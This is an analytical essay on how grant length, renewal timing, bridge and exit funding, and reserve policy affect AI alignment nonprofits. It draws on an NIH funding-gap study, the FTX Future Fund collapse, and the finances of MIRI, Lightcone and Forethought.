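How much this matters depends on how long an idea takes to test. In the original example, the group learns within a year whether the new method works. The new method is then the better choice if there is more than about a 17% chance that research in the second year will still matter, so the group would have to be very confident that it won't before preferring the known method.

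The answer changes if the test takes two years and produces nothing in the meantime. The new method is then worth 4.8 units over five years, compared with 5 for the known method, and comes out ahead only in the sixth year. A funder who thinks research will matter for only three more years should turn down the new method, and should also expect little from copying HHMI, whose investigators took four or five years to pull ahead.

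Short timelines are a good argument against slow research, but a much weaker one against risky research that fails quickly. Many experiments on language models take weeks or months, so an alignment group may be able to try several bold ideas in the time a biologist needs to try one. Theoretical work that might take a decade is harder to defend if timelines are short, unless AI systems can speed it up, as Resolution hopes.

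Short AI timelines do not clearly favour short grants. If only the next three years matter, a three-year grant covers all of them, and any time researchers spend on renewal applications is lost when their work is most valuable. The funder can't move its money to something more urgent in the second year, but a group with general support can redirect the money itself.

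## What happens when a grant lapses or a funder withdraws

A group can slow down long before its grant runs out. Hiring usually stops first, because new researchers want some assurance that the job will last. If the next grant arrives late, people start to leave, and if a major funder withdraws, the group may have to close.

### How a renewal date stops hiring

Suppose an alignment group depends on one grant for all its funding. It needs four months to recruit a researcher, and it won't make an offer unless it can promise at least six months of pay. It can therefore start a search only while it has at least ten months of funding left, which is the first two months of a 12-month grant or the first 26 months of a 36-month grant.

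If the group instead gets three one-year grants in a row for the same total, it can start searches in only 6 of the 36 months, even though the funder renews every time.

The timing of the renewal notice also matters. The table shows how many months of each funding cycle are open for new searches, assuming the funder always renews for the same length.

| Grant length | Decision 4 months before the end | Decision on the last day | Decision and money 3 months late |
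|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 15 |
| 24 months | 18 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 14 of 27 |
| 36 months | 30 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 26 of 39 |

For a group to keep hiring without interruption, the funder would have to decide on renewal ten months before the grant ends. That is reasonable in month 26 of a three-year grant. In a one-year grant it means deciding in month two, when the group has done almost nothing the funder could judge.

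Nonprofits also have to apply early to get an early decision. The funding platform Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and takes applications until two months before it announces recommendations. Funders then have two months to send the money. A group that just misses a deadline could wait five months for an answer and another two for payment, so to be safe it would have to apply seven months before its money ran out, which is month five of a one-year grant.

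Notice periods can also force a group to act before it knows whether a grant will be renewed. If the group owes its staff three months' notice and has no other money, it has to give notice in month nine of a 12-month grant. If the funder doesn't decide until month eleven, the group must either dismiss people it hopes to keep or risk being unable to pay them. Some employers have to warn staff much earlier. One scientist interviewed for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* described a union contract that required six months' warning if the next grant wasn't secure. People who get such a warning may look for other jobs, even if the grant is later renewed on time.

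Each renewal also takes time that managers could spend supervising research or interviewing candidates. If a renewal takes a director three months, three one-year grants take nine months of the director's time, compared with three months for a single three-year grant.

Many groups probably take more risk in hiring than this. A group that puts its chance of renewal at 90% may recruit in month eight and tell candidates that the grant may not be renewed. That can be sensible, but the recruit carries much of the risk, and the candidates with the best alternatives are the most likely to turn the job down.

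### Delayed grants at American laboratories

The best evidence on funding gaps comes from the same paper, in which the economist Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues studied the NIH's standard research grant, the R01. These grants usually last four or five years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew them. The study covered only grants that the NIH renewed, so every laboratory in it eventually got its money. In about a fifth of cases between 2005 and 2018, the new money started at least 30 days after the old grant expired. Half of these gaps lasted 88 days or more.

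Tham and colleagues used spending records from 33 universities to find everyone each laboratory paid in the year before its grant expired, then followed them through US tax and earnings records. Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and about 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. They compared how people's careers changed after a funding interruption with changes over the same period in laboratories whose money arrived on time.

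| Group | Rise in the chance of having no US earnings | Share of the rise due to people who had left the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in single-R01 laboratories | 3 percentage points, or about 40% | About half |
| Postdocs and graduate students in them | 6.1 points, or about 60% | 70% |
| Faculty in them | No effect found | – |
| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | No effect found | – |

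The economists used the 2020 census to identify who had left the country. The rise in people without US earnings lasted at least five years, so a delay of a few months drove some of these people out of American science for good. Most of them also published less afterwards. Among people from single-R01 laboratories who kept working in the US, an interruption lowered earnings by 20% relative to people whose funding had continued.

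The results held up when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of times a scientist had to revise and resubmit an application. This adjustment matters because the NIH may be slower to renew weaker laboratories, whose staff would have left anyway, and the chance of an interruption rose by 12 percentage points with each resubmission. The interrupted single-R01 laboratories had, if anything, published more papers a year beforehand (12.4 against 9.1). The earnings result is less certain because it covers only people who stayed in US jobs every year after the interruption, and they may differ from those who didn't.

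Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of 30 to 90 days. This may be because much of the harm comes from uncertainty rather than unpaid wages. When a grant expires, the laboratory often doesn't know whether or when the NIH will renew it. One scientist told the economists that a technician had to look for work because of the uncertainty and had already started a new job when the money came through.

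Like a laboratory with a single R01 grant, an alignment group with a single funder has no other money to pay its staff when a grant is late. Salaries are the main cost for both. In an earlier sample of single-R01 laboratories, the median laboratory spent $13,900 a month on staff and $900 on suppliers, so it couldn't save much by buying less. Alignment groups spend more on computing, which they can cut quickly, but their researchers may then be unable to run experiments.

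The protected laboratories had several grants, but not necessarily several funders, because the economists counted only R01s and similar NIH awards. So two grants from Coefficient Giving that end at different times might get an alignment group through a delay, but they would help much less if Coefficient stopped funding the group altogether.

Some of the findings probably apply poorly to alignment nonprofits. Universities generally keep employing faculty when a grant lapses, but an alignment nonprofit may pay its director and senior researchers from the same grant as everyone else, so a funding gap could affect senior staff in a way the NIH delays did not. An alignment researcher who leaves for an AI company may also well earn more, rather than 20% less. The nonprofit would still lose the researcher, but the field might not, depending on what they work on next.

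The study also leaves out grants that the NIH never renewed. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year, so the study measures the effect of late funding only for the minority of grants that were renewed.

### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The field's main sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder funded long-term causes, including AI safety, through the Future Fund, which had launched that February and planned to give away at least $100M, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year. It granted around $100M before it shut down, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

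Accounts of how the collapse affected AI safety often cite a much larger number, $530M. It comes from a New York Times report on how much FTX had given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* explains that $500M of this was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company, rather than a grant. That leaves about $30M for the other organisations, an average of a little over $400,000 each. The same article gives $30M as the amount the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The fund's grants included $1.25M to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and $1.5M to Cornell University.

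So nonprofits and universities could have lost at most roughly $30M from these grants. The actual loss depends on how much FTX had already paid and how much the recipients had to give back. The $30M doesn't include grants that groups were hoping for but FTX had not yet promised, which might have been worth far more, given the fund's plans.

Groups that had already received their FTX grants also had a problem, because creditors can sometimes recover money that a bankrupt company gave away. Suppose a group spends $50,000 a month and has $600,000 in the bank, $250,000 of it from FTX. If it sets the FTX money aside in case it has to return it, its runway falls from 12 months to 7. It then has to stop recruiting under the ten-month rule, even though it hasn't returned any money.

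Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from affected FTX grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and community building. Grantees could apply if they had never received their promised money, or if they had received it but wanted to return it. The form was short, and applicants could attach what they had already written for FTX. Open Philanthropy promised to try to answer urgent requests by the applicant's deadline and most others within six weeks.

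Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the FTX grants. It expected its standard for funding to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable share of applications, although it would give some weight to stability. A commenter asked whether it would promise to cover any money grantees had to repay to FTX's creditors, which might cost little and let them keep working. A staff member replied that it did not expect to. Another commenter pointed out that creditors have more reason to sue a small nonprofit if they know a rich foundation will pay.

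Open Philanthropy also paused its grants for long-term causes that November because of FTX's collapse and a fall in Meta's share price, according to a summary of its announcement on Longterm Wiki. A group that had raised money from both FTX and Open Philanthropy could therefore have found that neither was making new grants, which would have reduced the benefit of having two funders.

Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees with career transitions, which suggests that some of them were leaving the work FTX had funded. It recorded its rescue grants to organisations among its other grants, so the full size of the rescue is hard to work out.

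### Recent cases

The recent public accounts mostly describe close calls, because groups appealing for money have good reason to write about their difficulties, and perhaps to exaggerate them, while groups that have closed have little reason to write anything. The accounts therefore give a clearer picture of threatened cuts than of actual ones.

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4M of its $6M target, including $1.6M in matching money from the SFF. About 71% of the $1.8M from other donors arrived on or after December 25, so MIRI could hardly have planned its 2026 hiring before the year began. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI said the shortfall meant it expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising during 2026. An anonymous donor offered $2.9M in January, and Moskovitz gave $10M shortly afterwards.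 These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, which it said would make it "much more confident in making new hires". MIRI clearly thought a lack of money was holding hiring back, though it doesn't say that it had frozen hiring.

Lightcone Infrastructure came much closer to closing. It runs the AI Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, the discussion site LessWrong, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone reported less than a month of runway. It needed about $2M to operate as usual through 2026. If it couldn't raise $1.4M or get firm promises of more, its head, Oliver Habryka, expected to shut it down and sell the campus.

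Lightcone pays $1M a year in interest on its campus mortgage, and it deferred the 2023 payment because of the disruption that followed FTX's collapse. It then tried to raise $3M to cover two payments in 2024 but raised just over $2M, so it deferred that year's payment too. It caught up in 2025, three years after FTX failed.

Lightcone says many of its former institutional funders have stopped giving or now give much less because of political or institutional constraints, not because they think less of its work. Lightcone had an incentive to say this, since it was writing a fundraising appeal, but Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, did publicly describe LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as strongly positive. If Lightcone's account is right, good work was not enough to keep its funding.

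By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised on one donation site, just above the minimum for survival and excluding any donations through other channels. Lightcone had planned to survive on the minimum by mortgaging a neighbouring property, at a cost of about $70,000 a year in interest and some lost income from the campus. It stayed open and launched Lightcone Commons later in 2026.

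Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was in a similar but less severe position. It had money until mid-December 2026 and was hiring. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought said it had a strong pool of candidates and expected to hire at least three of them, but warned that it might have to hire or support fewer people than it thought best.

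Forethought's basic plan for 2026 cost $4.1M and paid for about 13 full-time staff, while its expanded plan cost $5.1M and paid for about 16. If Forethought had spent at the higher rate all year without raising more, its money would have run out around early October instead of mid-December. It asked donors for $2.4M to continue the basic plan until June 2027, or $3.9M for the expanded one. Forethought wrote its warning before it had finished hiring, so the warning is good evidence that runway was limiting its plans, but not that a particular researcher went unhired.

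The Long-Term Future Fund was itself a funder, and it closed for reasons other than a lack of money. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives the reasons of its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh. He and the other managers ran it part-time and thought they had more useful things to do. Many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, were also legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund. The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35M since 2017, so people starting out had relied on it for years.

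A funder that runs out of staff can be as much of a problem for applicants as one that runs out of money. The fund moved most of its pending applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants agreed. It had usually answered within 21 days, but these applicants now had to wait for recommendations due by October 23, two months after the round's deadline. The new Transformative AI Fund also warned that its answers would be slow at first. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* points out that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD.

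Still, the closure was fairly orderly. The old managers were to direct up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest would help start the new fund. FTX's grantees had no similar arrangement because their funder had no money left.

### Deciding early

The easiest remedy is for the funder to decide on renewal sooner, as Coefficient Giving does with its top-ups. A funder that was going to renew anyway loses little by deciding early, and by the earlier calculation, a decision four months before the end of a one-year grant triples the time available for hiring.

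A nonprofit that applies early for renewal can still face a gap in funding. NIH scientists usually begin their renewal applications about a year before a grant ends, yet a fifth of those who succeed still have a gap. Repeated applications and late federal budgets cause some of the delay, and the scientists can't do much about either. A private foundation doesn't have to wait for Congress, so it should be able to promise a decision date and keep to it. Even a refusal is more useful if it comes early, because the nonprofit can use the remaining months of its grant to look for other money.

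A funder that decides on renewal well before a grant ends has less evidence to go on. This matters little for a group with a long record. For a new group that would otherwise get a one-year grant, the funder could make the first grant 18 months long and decide after 12. The funder would then have a full year of work to judge, and the group would still have six months of funding left.

### Bridging a gap

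A bridge grant keeps a group going while it waits for a decision or for money that is already on its way. Suppose a group that spends $200,000 a month faces a three-month gap. A funder could advance it $600,000 and subtract that from the renewal. If the chance of renewal is 80%, the funder expects to lose 20% of $600,000, or $120,000. The bridge is worth funding if the gap would do more than $120,000 of damage, which seems likely if the group would lose two or three researchers who each take months to replace. If the renewal fails, the money gives the group three months to wind down.

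The NIH study suggests that existing bridge funding is often inadequate. Universities sometimes cover a laboratory while it waits for funding, but the scientists interviewed thought the sums would be too small to prevent staff losses. A grants administrator also said that universities were more willing to pay for one-off purchases such as equipment than for salaries, although the laboratories mainly needed money for salaries.

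If, as the finding about short gaps suggests, gaps of one to three months do as much harm as longer ones, bridge funding that arrives in the third month may be too late. A firm promise of money before the grant expires could keep more staff than a larger payment afterwards.

Some alignment funders offer bridge funding, such as the early grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made to Palisade Research and METR in 2025. Under SFF's 2026 rules, applicants needed an early grant to be sure of consideration in the main round. A group that fails to get one may therefore have no money while it waits and no guarantee that SFF will consider it.

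Lightcone Commons lets funders give selected grantors a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 between rounds, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back to the grantor's budget. If the project wins nothing, the budget is usually not replenished, although funders can refund some of the money for projects that almost succeeded. The grantor in effect insures the project against a bad result in the round. This should work well for small projects, but covering an organisation's payroll for three months would take a much larger budget.

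### Leaving slowly

In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96M for Lightcone over two years, of which $2.59M supported LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* labels the other $370,000 an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

Lightcone survived, which is some evidence that the approach can work, but it was nearly out of money again by the end of 2025. It used $3.1M of donations that year, and at that rate the $370,000 exit grant would last about six weeks. That somewhat understates the grant's value, since it was for only part of Lightcone's work and the $3.1M included a late interest payment. Lightcone also had to replace the money for LessWrong, mostly from individual donors, which was the bigger problem.

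An exit grant has to last long enough for the group to find another funder. A six-month exit grant would barely cover the wait for a decision in the SFF's 2026 main round, leaving no time to prepare the application or to try another funder if it was rejected. Two years of reduced funding, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives, would allow several attempts and an orderly closure if they all failed.

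Extra time to raise money doesn't help if there are no other funders to ask. No other funder is close to Coefficient Giving's size, so if it stops funding a group that spends several million dollars a year, even a generous exit grant may only delay the group's closure. Small groups have a better chance of surviving because a few individual donors can replace the lost funding.

All of these remedies, except bridge funding from someone else, require the original funder to still have money and be willing to help. FTX's grantees had to rely on other funders and their own savings.

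## How much money should a group hold in reserve?

Reserves can cover a group's expenses when funders pay late, but money held in reserve isn't paying for research. Even groups with similar missions set different targets. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months of spending, while MIRI (2025) aims for at least two years.

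### How a reserve policy works

A reserve policy is a written rule, approved by the board, on how much the group keeps, who may spend it and how the group refills it. The Greater Washington Society of CPAs' *Board-Designated Operating Reserve Policy Toolkit for Small & Midsize Nonprofit Organizations* (2023) suggests a minimum of about three months of spending, measured at the lowest point of the year.

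In the guide's sample policy, the executive director can borrow up to $10,000 from the reserve without approval if money already due to the group will repay it within three months. The director must tell the treasurer in writing. Larger or longer loans need a repayment schedule and the approval of the board's executive committee. If the group can't repay the money on time, a majority of the board has to approve the withdrawal. A group with monthly expenses of $400,000 spends $10,000 in less than a day, so it would need a much higher limit, perhaps one month's payroll.

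A group refills its reserve by spending less than it raises. The guide suggests budgeting a contribution to the reserve each year, and adding one-off gifts and the salaries saved while posts are vacant.

The board can set aside only money without donor restrictions. A project grant rarely leaves a group with any such money, especially if the funder pays only for documented costs, as UK AISI does. General support can build a reserve, but slowly. Suppose a group spends $4.8M a year, gets half of that from general support, and saves 5% of that half. It saves $120,000 a year and needs ten years to build a three-month reserve of $1.2M.

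Large reserves therefore tend to come from large gifts. A few funders give money specifically for reserves. The Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* describes $7.6M in grants to prepare grantees for the fund's closure at the end of 2023. The accountants' guide advises groups to agree on the wording of such a grant in advance, so that the money becomes unrestricted once the board adds it to the reserve.

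### Working out a target

Suppose a group spends $400,000 a month, and one funder covers $240,000 (60%) of that. The group wants to survive a six-month delay from that funder and still have enough left to close in an orderly way if the money never comes.

The delay would cost 6 × $240,000 = $1.44M. The group would need another $0.8M to cover two months of full spending while it works through notice periods, hands over its research and ends its lease. The total is $2.24M, or 5.6 months of spending. This estimate is slightly cautious because it assumes that the other funders stop paying once the group starts to close. If they kept paying, the group would need $1.92M, or 4.8 months of spending.

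Now suppose two funders pay 30% each instead. If only one of them is late, the delay costs $0.72M.

| Who is late | Cost of the delay | Reserve, with closure | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder that pays 60% | $1.44M | $2.24M | 5.6 |
| One of two funders that pay 30% each | $0.72M | $1.52M | 3.8 |
| Both of them | $1.44M | $2.24M | 5.6 |

Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of a long delay in any year. If the delays are independent, both funders are late in 4% of years, so a reserve of $1.52M is enough in the other 96%. If anything that delays one funder also delays the other, $1.52M falls short in 20% of years. In those years, the group would have only three months before it had to start closing.

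A second funder reduces the reserve a group needs only if the two funders' payments would be late for different reasons. Alignment funders often share causes of delay. For example, Open Philanthropy paused some of its own grants when FTX collapsed, and Moskovitz now funds both Coefficient Giving and the SFF.

The target also depends on how long it takes to replace a funder that leaves for good. If that takes a year instead of six months, the group with one main funder needs $3.68M, or 9.2 months of spending.

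Groups should also be careful about counting money they only expect. When MIRI estimated its reserves in 2019, it included $600,000 it expected from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but the grant turned out to be $300,000 (MIRI, 2020).

### MIRI's six years without a fundraiser

MIRI has published more about its reserves than most alignment groups. For most of its history since 2000, it did technical research on how to build very capable AI safely. In 2019, when it was growing quickly, it asked donors for $1M to bring its reserves to between 15 and 18 months of spending so that it could honor its salary commitments (MIRI, 2019). It then raised so much that it didn't hold another fundraiser until December 2025.

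| Year | Spending | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $6M | Last fundraiser for six years |
| 2020 | $7.7M | Large Open Philanthropy grant; main research project fails |
| 2021 | $5.4M–$7.7M | Two very large cryptocurrency gifts; MIRI cuts back its research |
| 2022 | $5.4M | MIRI is still reconsidering its strategy |
| 2023 | $5.4M–$7.7M | Shift towards policy and public communication |
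| 2024 | About $5.6M | New staff; MIRI drops a planned fundraiser |
| 2025 | About $7.1M | A bestselling book on the dangers of superintelligent AI; first fundraiser since 2019 |

The Open Philanthropy grant was worth $7.7M over two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6.2M of that as general support. This grant and the rest of an earlier one covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget, the same share as in the example above.

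The 2021 gifts were even larger. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15.6M from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4M from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6M from 2025. These limits had a similar effect to a reserve, since MIRI couldn't spend everything on rapid growth and was sure of having money several years later. They weren't strictly a reserve, because the donor, not the board, held the money back.

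These two gifts and the Open Philanthropy grant came to $27.7M, about four years of MIRI's spending. At almost the same time, MIRI lost confidence in its research. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI said some staff were leaving and it was looking for a new plan.

MIRI did not settle on a strategy until 2023, when it concluded that alignment research was moving too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. It decided to work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while keeping a small amount of technical research. In a newsletter, MIRI called public communication and policy change its "new top priority".

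The change then took most of another year to carry out. MIRI (2024) reported that it had spent the year hiring and training new staff. It had planned a fundraiser but decided against it because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well, leaving it with $16M, enough for just over two years of spending.

Most of that reserve was in stocks and bonds, which the accountants' guide advises small and midsize nonprofits to avoid. If MIRI had invested three quarters of the $16M, a 20% market fall would have cost it $2.4M, or about four months of spending. The same fall might also have hurt its donors, many of whom hold technology shares or cryptocurrency, just when MIRI needed them.

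MIRI expected to have $10M left at the end of 2025 and to spend about $8M in 2026. It set out to raise $6M to bring its reserves to $16M, or two years of spending at that rate. It fell $2.6M short because about 350 donors gave $1.8M instead of the $4.4M it had hoped for from donors. MIRI reports that 155 of them had given before and provided 62% of this money, so the other 38% came from new supporters.

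MIRI received $3.4M from the fundraiser, and in June 2026 it announced $12.9M from Moskovitz and an anonymous donor. This brought its total to about $26M before subtracting any of that year's spending, or enough for 3.3 years at its expected budget.

### Honest change or protection from judgement?

MIRI's history supports two different views of large reserves. The favourable view is that the money let MIRI admit that a project had failed and look for a better one. MIRI described the failure publicly before it had a replacement. A group with six months of funding would have had a strong reason to call the project a partial success and ask donors to continue it.

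MIRI's spending fell by 30% between 2020 and 2022, while it looked for a new direction, even though it had the money to spend more. When MIRI (2024) posted a strategy update on the EA Forum, several readers praised the organization for changing course, and one admired the humility that must have taken.

The critical view is that the reserve let MIRI avoid outside judgement for years. In December 2020 MIRI said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid, and it did not run another fundraiser for five years. It spent between $29M and $34M in that time, including at least $10.8M in 2021 and 2022, when it had no settled strategy. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on MIRI's fundraising post on the EA Forum (MIRI, 2025), thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

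Some outsiders also thought the new direction was a mistake. One commenter on the 2024 update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. A donor who agreed could refuse to give more but could not stop MIRI from spending the money it already had.

MIRI's earlier history makes the reserve look less essential, because it shows that a group can change direction while asking donors for money. MIRI also changed its main focus in 2013 and 2017, and it was still running fundraisers in 2017. However, it had a new research plan to show donors that year, whereas in 2020 it had no replacement for the plan that had failed.

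It's also unclear how much outside judgement would have helped. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) says that the year before, the funder had found it hard to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research. If MIRI's largest institutional funder struggled, a few hundred small donors would probably have struggled more. A fundraiser is also a poor measure of what donors think overall, since in 2026 Moskovitz alone gave more than five times what those small donors had given in December.

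The favourable view seems right about 2020, since a shorter runway would have made MIRI's admission much more damaging. It is less convincing as a defence of the years that followed. MIRI could have kept its reserve and still published a yearly account of what it had tried, what it had cost and what it had learned. One reader of the 2025 appeal asked for this. The employee replied that MIRI publishes some lists of outputs and some budget figures in some years, but wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific known product should give less to MIRI.

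Nobody can say whether a smaller reserve would have made MIRI choose faster or shut down. But the case suggests that funders who give a group several years of funding should agree with it at the start on how it will report failures, because they will have little leverage later.

### What other nonprofits hold

MIRI's target is unusually high. The table converts several published targets and limits into money for the group in the example.

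| Source | Reserve | For a group spending $400,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants' guide, suggested minimum | 3 months | $1.2M |
| Common rule of thumb | Up to 6 months | $2.4M |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, target | 12 months | $4.8M |
| MIRI, 2019 target | 15–18 months | $6M–$7.2M |
| MIRI, 2025 target | At least 24 months | $9.6M |
| BBB Wise Giving Alliance, maximum | 36 months | $14.4M |

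The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, an American charity watchdog, tells charities not to accumulate money they could use for current programmes. Its limit is three times the past year's spending or three times the current year's budget, whichever is higher. An $8M budget implies a limit of $24M. If all of MIRI's $26M was unrestricted, MIRI was slightly over that limit, although ordinary spending would soon have brought it back under.

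The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted $400,000 to keep its 12-month reserve while hiring more staff in 2026. Its executive director had stepped down in January 2025, its research director had left in August, and it had cut back its efforts to build a community of researchers. A year of reserves is enough to survive a late grant and replace a director, but it would not have covered MIRI's search for a new strategy, which took more than two years, unless donors had kept giving while MIRI had no plan.

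Most nonprofits have much less than either group wants. In a 2025 survey by the Nonprofit Finance Fund, 52% had three months of operating cash or less, up from 39% in 2021, according to CLA's *Operating Reserve Policies and Finding the Right Balance*. Calabrese found in *Running on Empty* that size was not an important predictor of reserves among American nonprofits. He also found lower reserves where public funding was concentrated, although the calculation above suggests that a group with concentrated funding needs more.

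In *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes*, some executives admitted they had no true reserve but believed they had other ways to get through a difficult period. Lightcone's plan to mortgage a neighbouring property is an example from AI alignment. A group that rents its office and owns little besides computers has nothing similar to borrow against.

### Do reserves work, and do donors mind?

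In *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, Calabrese (2018) used data on American nonprofits from 1995 to 2011 and found that reserves only slightly reduced the shortfall in spending during bad times. He concluded that six months of reserves is too little to keep all spending on its usual path, though it may be enough to limit the cuts while a nonprofit looks for other money.

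He also tested whether managers use reserves to enrich themselves and found no evidence that they do. This is mildly reassuring, but MIRI's critics never accused its leaders of that, and an honest group can still spend years of reserves on an idea that doesn't work.

Donors seem to dislike very large reserves. Calabrese (2011), in *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?*, found that nonprofits received less in later contributions when their wealth counted as excessive. He recommends modest reserves. The accountants' guide suggests listing separate funds in the accounts, such as an operating reserve and a maintenance fund, so that readers don't think the group is hoarding. This may help with donors who only glance at the total, though careful donors will add the funds together.

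Alignment groups depend on relatively few, well-informed donors, who can ask what a reserve is for. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M when it already had more than a year of spending in reserve. Too small a reserve can also put off a funder such as Open Philanthropy, which checked how long a group's money would last before giving general support. A reserve with a stated purpose and a limit probably won't put off donors like these.

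### The argument for spending sooner

A better objection to large reserves is that research may be worth much more now than later. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that further alignment research stops being useful, because powerful AI has arrived or others have already made the decisive choices. Money held for three years then has only a 51% chance of still being useful. If it earns 5% a year in the meantime, each $1M saved is worth about $590,000 on average. If the yearly chance is 5% instead, the return almost exactly offsets the risk.

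MIRI's statements support the case for spending. In 2020 it wrote that alignment researchers were "working under a deadline", and in 2025 it said the next few years might be an important window of opportunity. A group that believes only the next three years matter can't sensibly plan to have two years of spending left when they end. It could, however, start with a large reserve and plan to spend it down. MIRI partly did this in 2025, when its reserve fell from $16M to about $10M before the fundraiser.

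The usual reply is that a group can regain funding quickly but can't rebuild a research team as fast. MIRI gained only eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, despite having plenty of money and running recruitment workshops. After it changed strategy, it needed about another year to hire and train a different kind of staff. The NIH study found that people who leave during a funding gap may never come back.

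Suppose the group in the example has 16 researchers, each costing $300,000 a year including overheads. A six-month delay drives away half of them, and the group can replace four a year, as MIRI did. The group takes two years to recover and loses eight researcher-years of work. It saves the salaries for those years, so the net loss is what an experienced team produces beyond what the same money would buy elsewhere. If the team produces twice as much as the money would buy elsewhere, the loss is worth $2.4M.

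If there is a 20% chance each year that research stops being useful, holding the $2.24M reserve costs about $0.36M a year after investment returns. The reserve is worth holding if the chance of such a funding delay is above 15% a year, which is plausible for a group with one main funder whose renewals are often late.

A two-year reserve of $9.6M is harder to justify. The extra $7.4M costs another $1.2M a year, and it helps only in a worse disaster, such as the permanent loss of the main funder. If the group lost all 16 researchers as a result, rebuilding the team would take four years and the loss would be worth $9.6M. The extra money is worth holding only if the chance of this is at least about 12% a year. The true threshold is higher, because the $9.6M includes some research that would have come too late to matter.

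The right size of reserve depends heavily on when a group expects powerful AI. If the chance of it arriving is 20% a year, a reserve of about six months looks reasonable and two years looks excessive for most groups. At 5% a year, even a two-year reserve has very little downside.

The reply about staff also fits MIRI poorly, because its reserve didn't keep its research team together. Some researchers left when their project failed, and the money instead preserved an organisation that could hire others. That was valuable if MIRI's leaders, reputation and donors were useful for the new work. A donor who doubted this might reasonably have preferred to fund a new policy group.

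Progress in AI could also weaken the case for protecting staff. If AI systems can do more of the research, as Resolution hopes, even a group with a small team could turn money into results quickly by buying computing power. But the same progress would give groups a new reason to save, since a dollar might buy much more research next year than it does today.

Groups could hold less in total if they shared a reserve. Suppose 20 groups like the one in the example each hold $2.24M, or $45M altogether. If each has an independent 20% chance of a long delay in any year, a shared fund of $18M could rescue eight of them at once, which would be enough in 99% of years. The remaining $27M could pay for research. But if most of the 20 depend on Coefficient Giving and it pays late, those groups will all need the money at the same time.

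## Does a rapid rise in funding make groups expand too soon?

A group expands too soon when it takes on permanent costs, such as salaries and a long lease, before its work, its managers or its next grant renewal can support them. A group that wins a large grant could save much of it, but it usually asked for the money in order to hire. The risk is growing in AI alignment because funders are offering far more money than they did a year ago, some of it to groups that barely exist yet.

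### How a large grant can end in layoffs

Suppose a group of 10 people spends $2.5M a year, or $250,000 per person. It wins a grant of $20M over two years and grows to 40 people, who cost $10M a year. The funder then renews at $5M a year. That is twice the group's original budget, but it covers only 20 people, so the group has to lay off the other 20.

This group got into trouble because it hired permanent staff with money that lasted two years, although it never spent more than it had.

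Hiring gradually leaves the group with some money when its funding falls. If it adds its 30 new people evenly over the first year, it averages 25 people and spends $6.25M. It spends $10M in the second year and has $3.75M left when the grant ends. The extra 20 people cost $5M a year, so the leftover money would pay them for another nine months if the funder lets the group carry it over.

A group can also run out of managers before it runs out of money. If one research lead can supervise five people, a group that grows from 10 to 40 needs seven leads instead of two. Either five of the eight original members who have never led a team have to start at once, or newcomers have to run most of the teams.

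Sometimes the work isn't ready for more people. Four people testing a new method may have no useful work for another twelve until they know whether the method works.

### How much more money is on offer

The table shows what three large funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they might give in 2026. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

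| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M | About $350M | Estimate from its first six months |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250M | Rough estimate |

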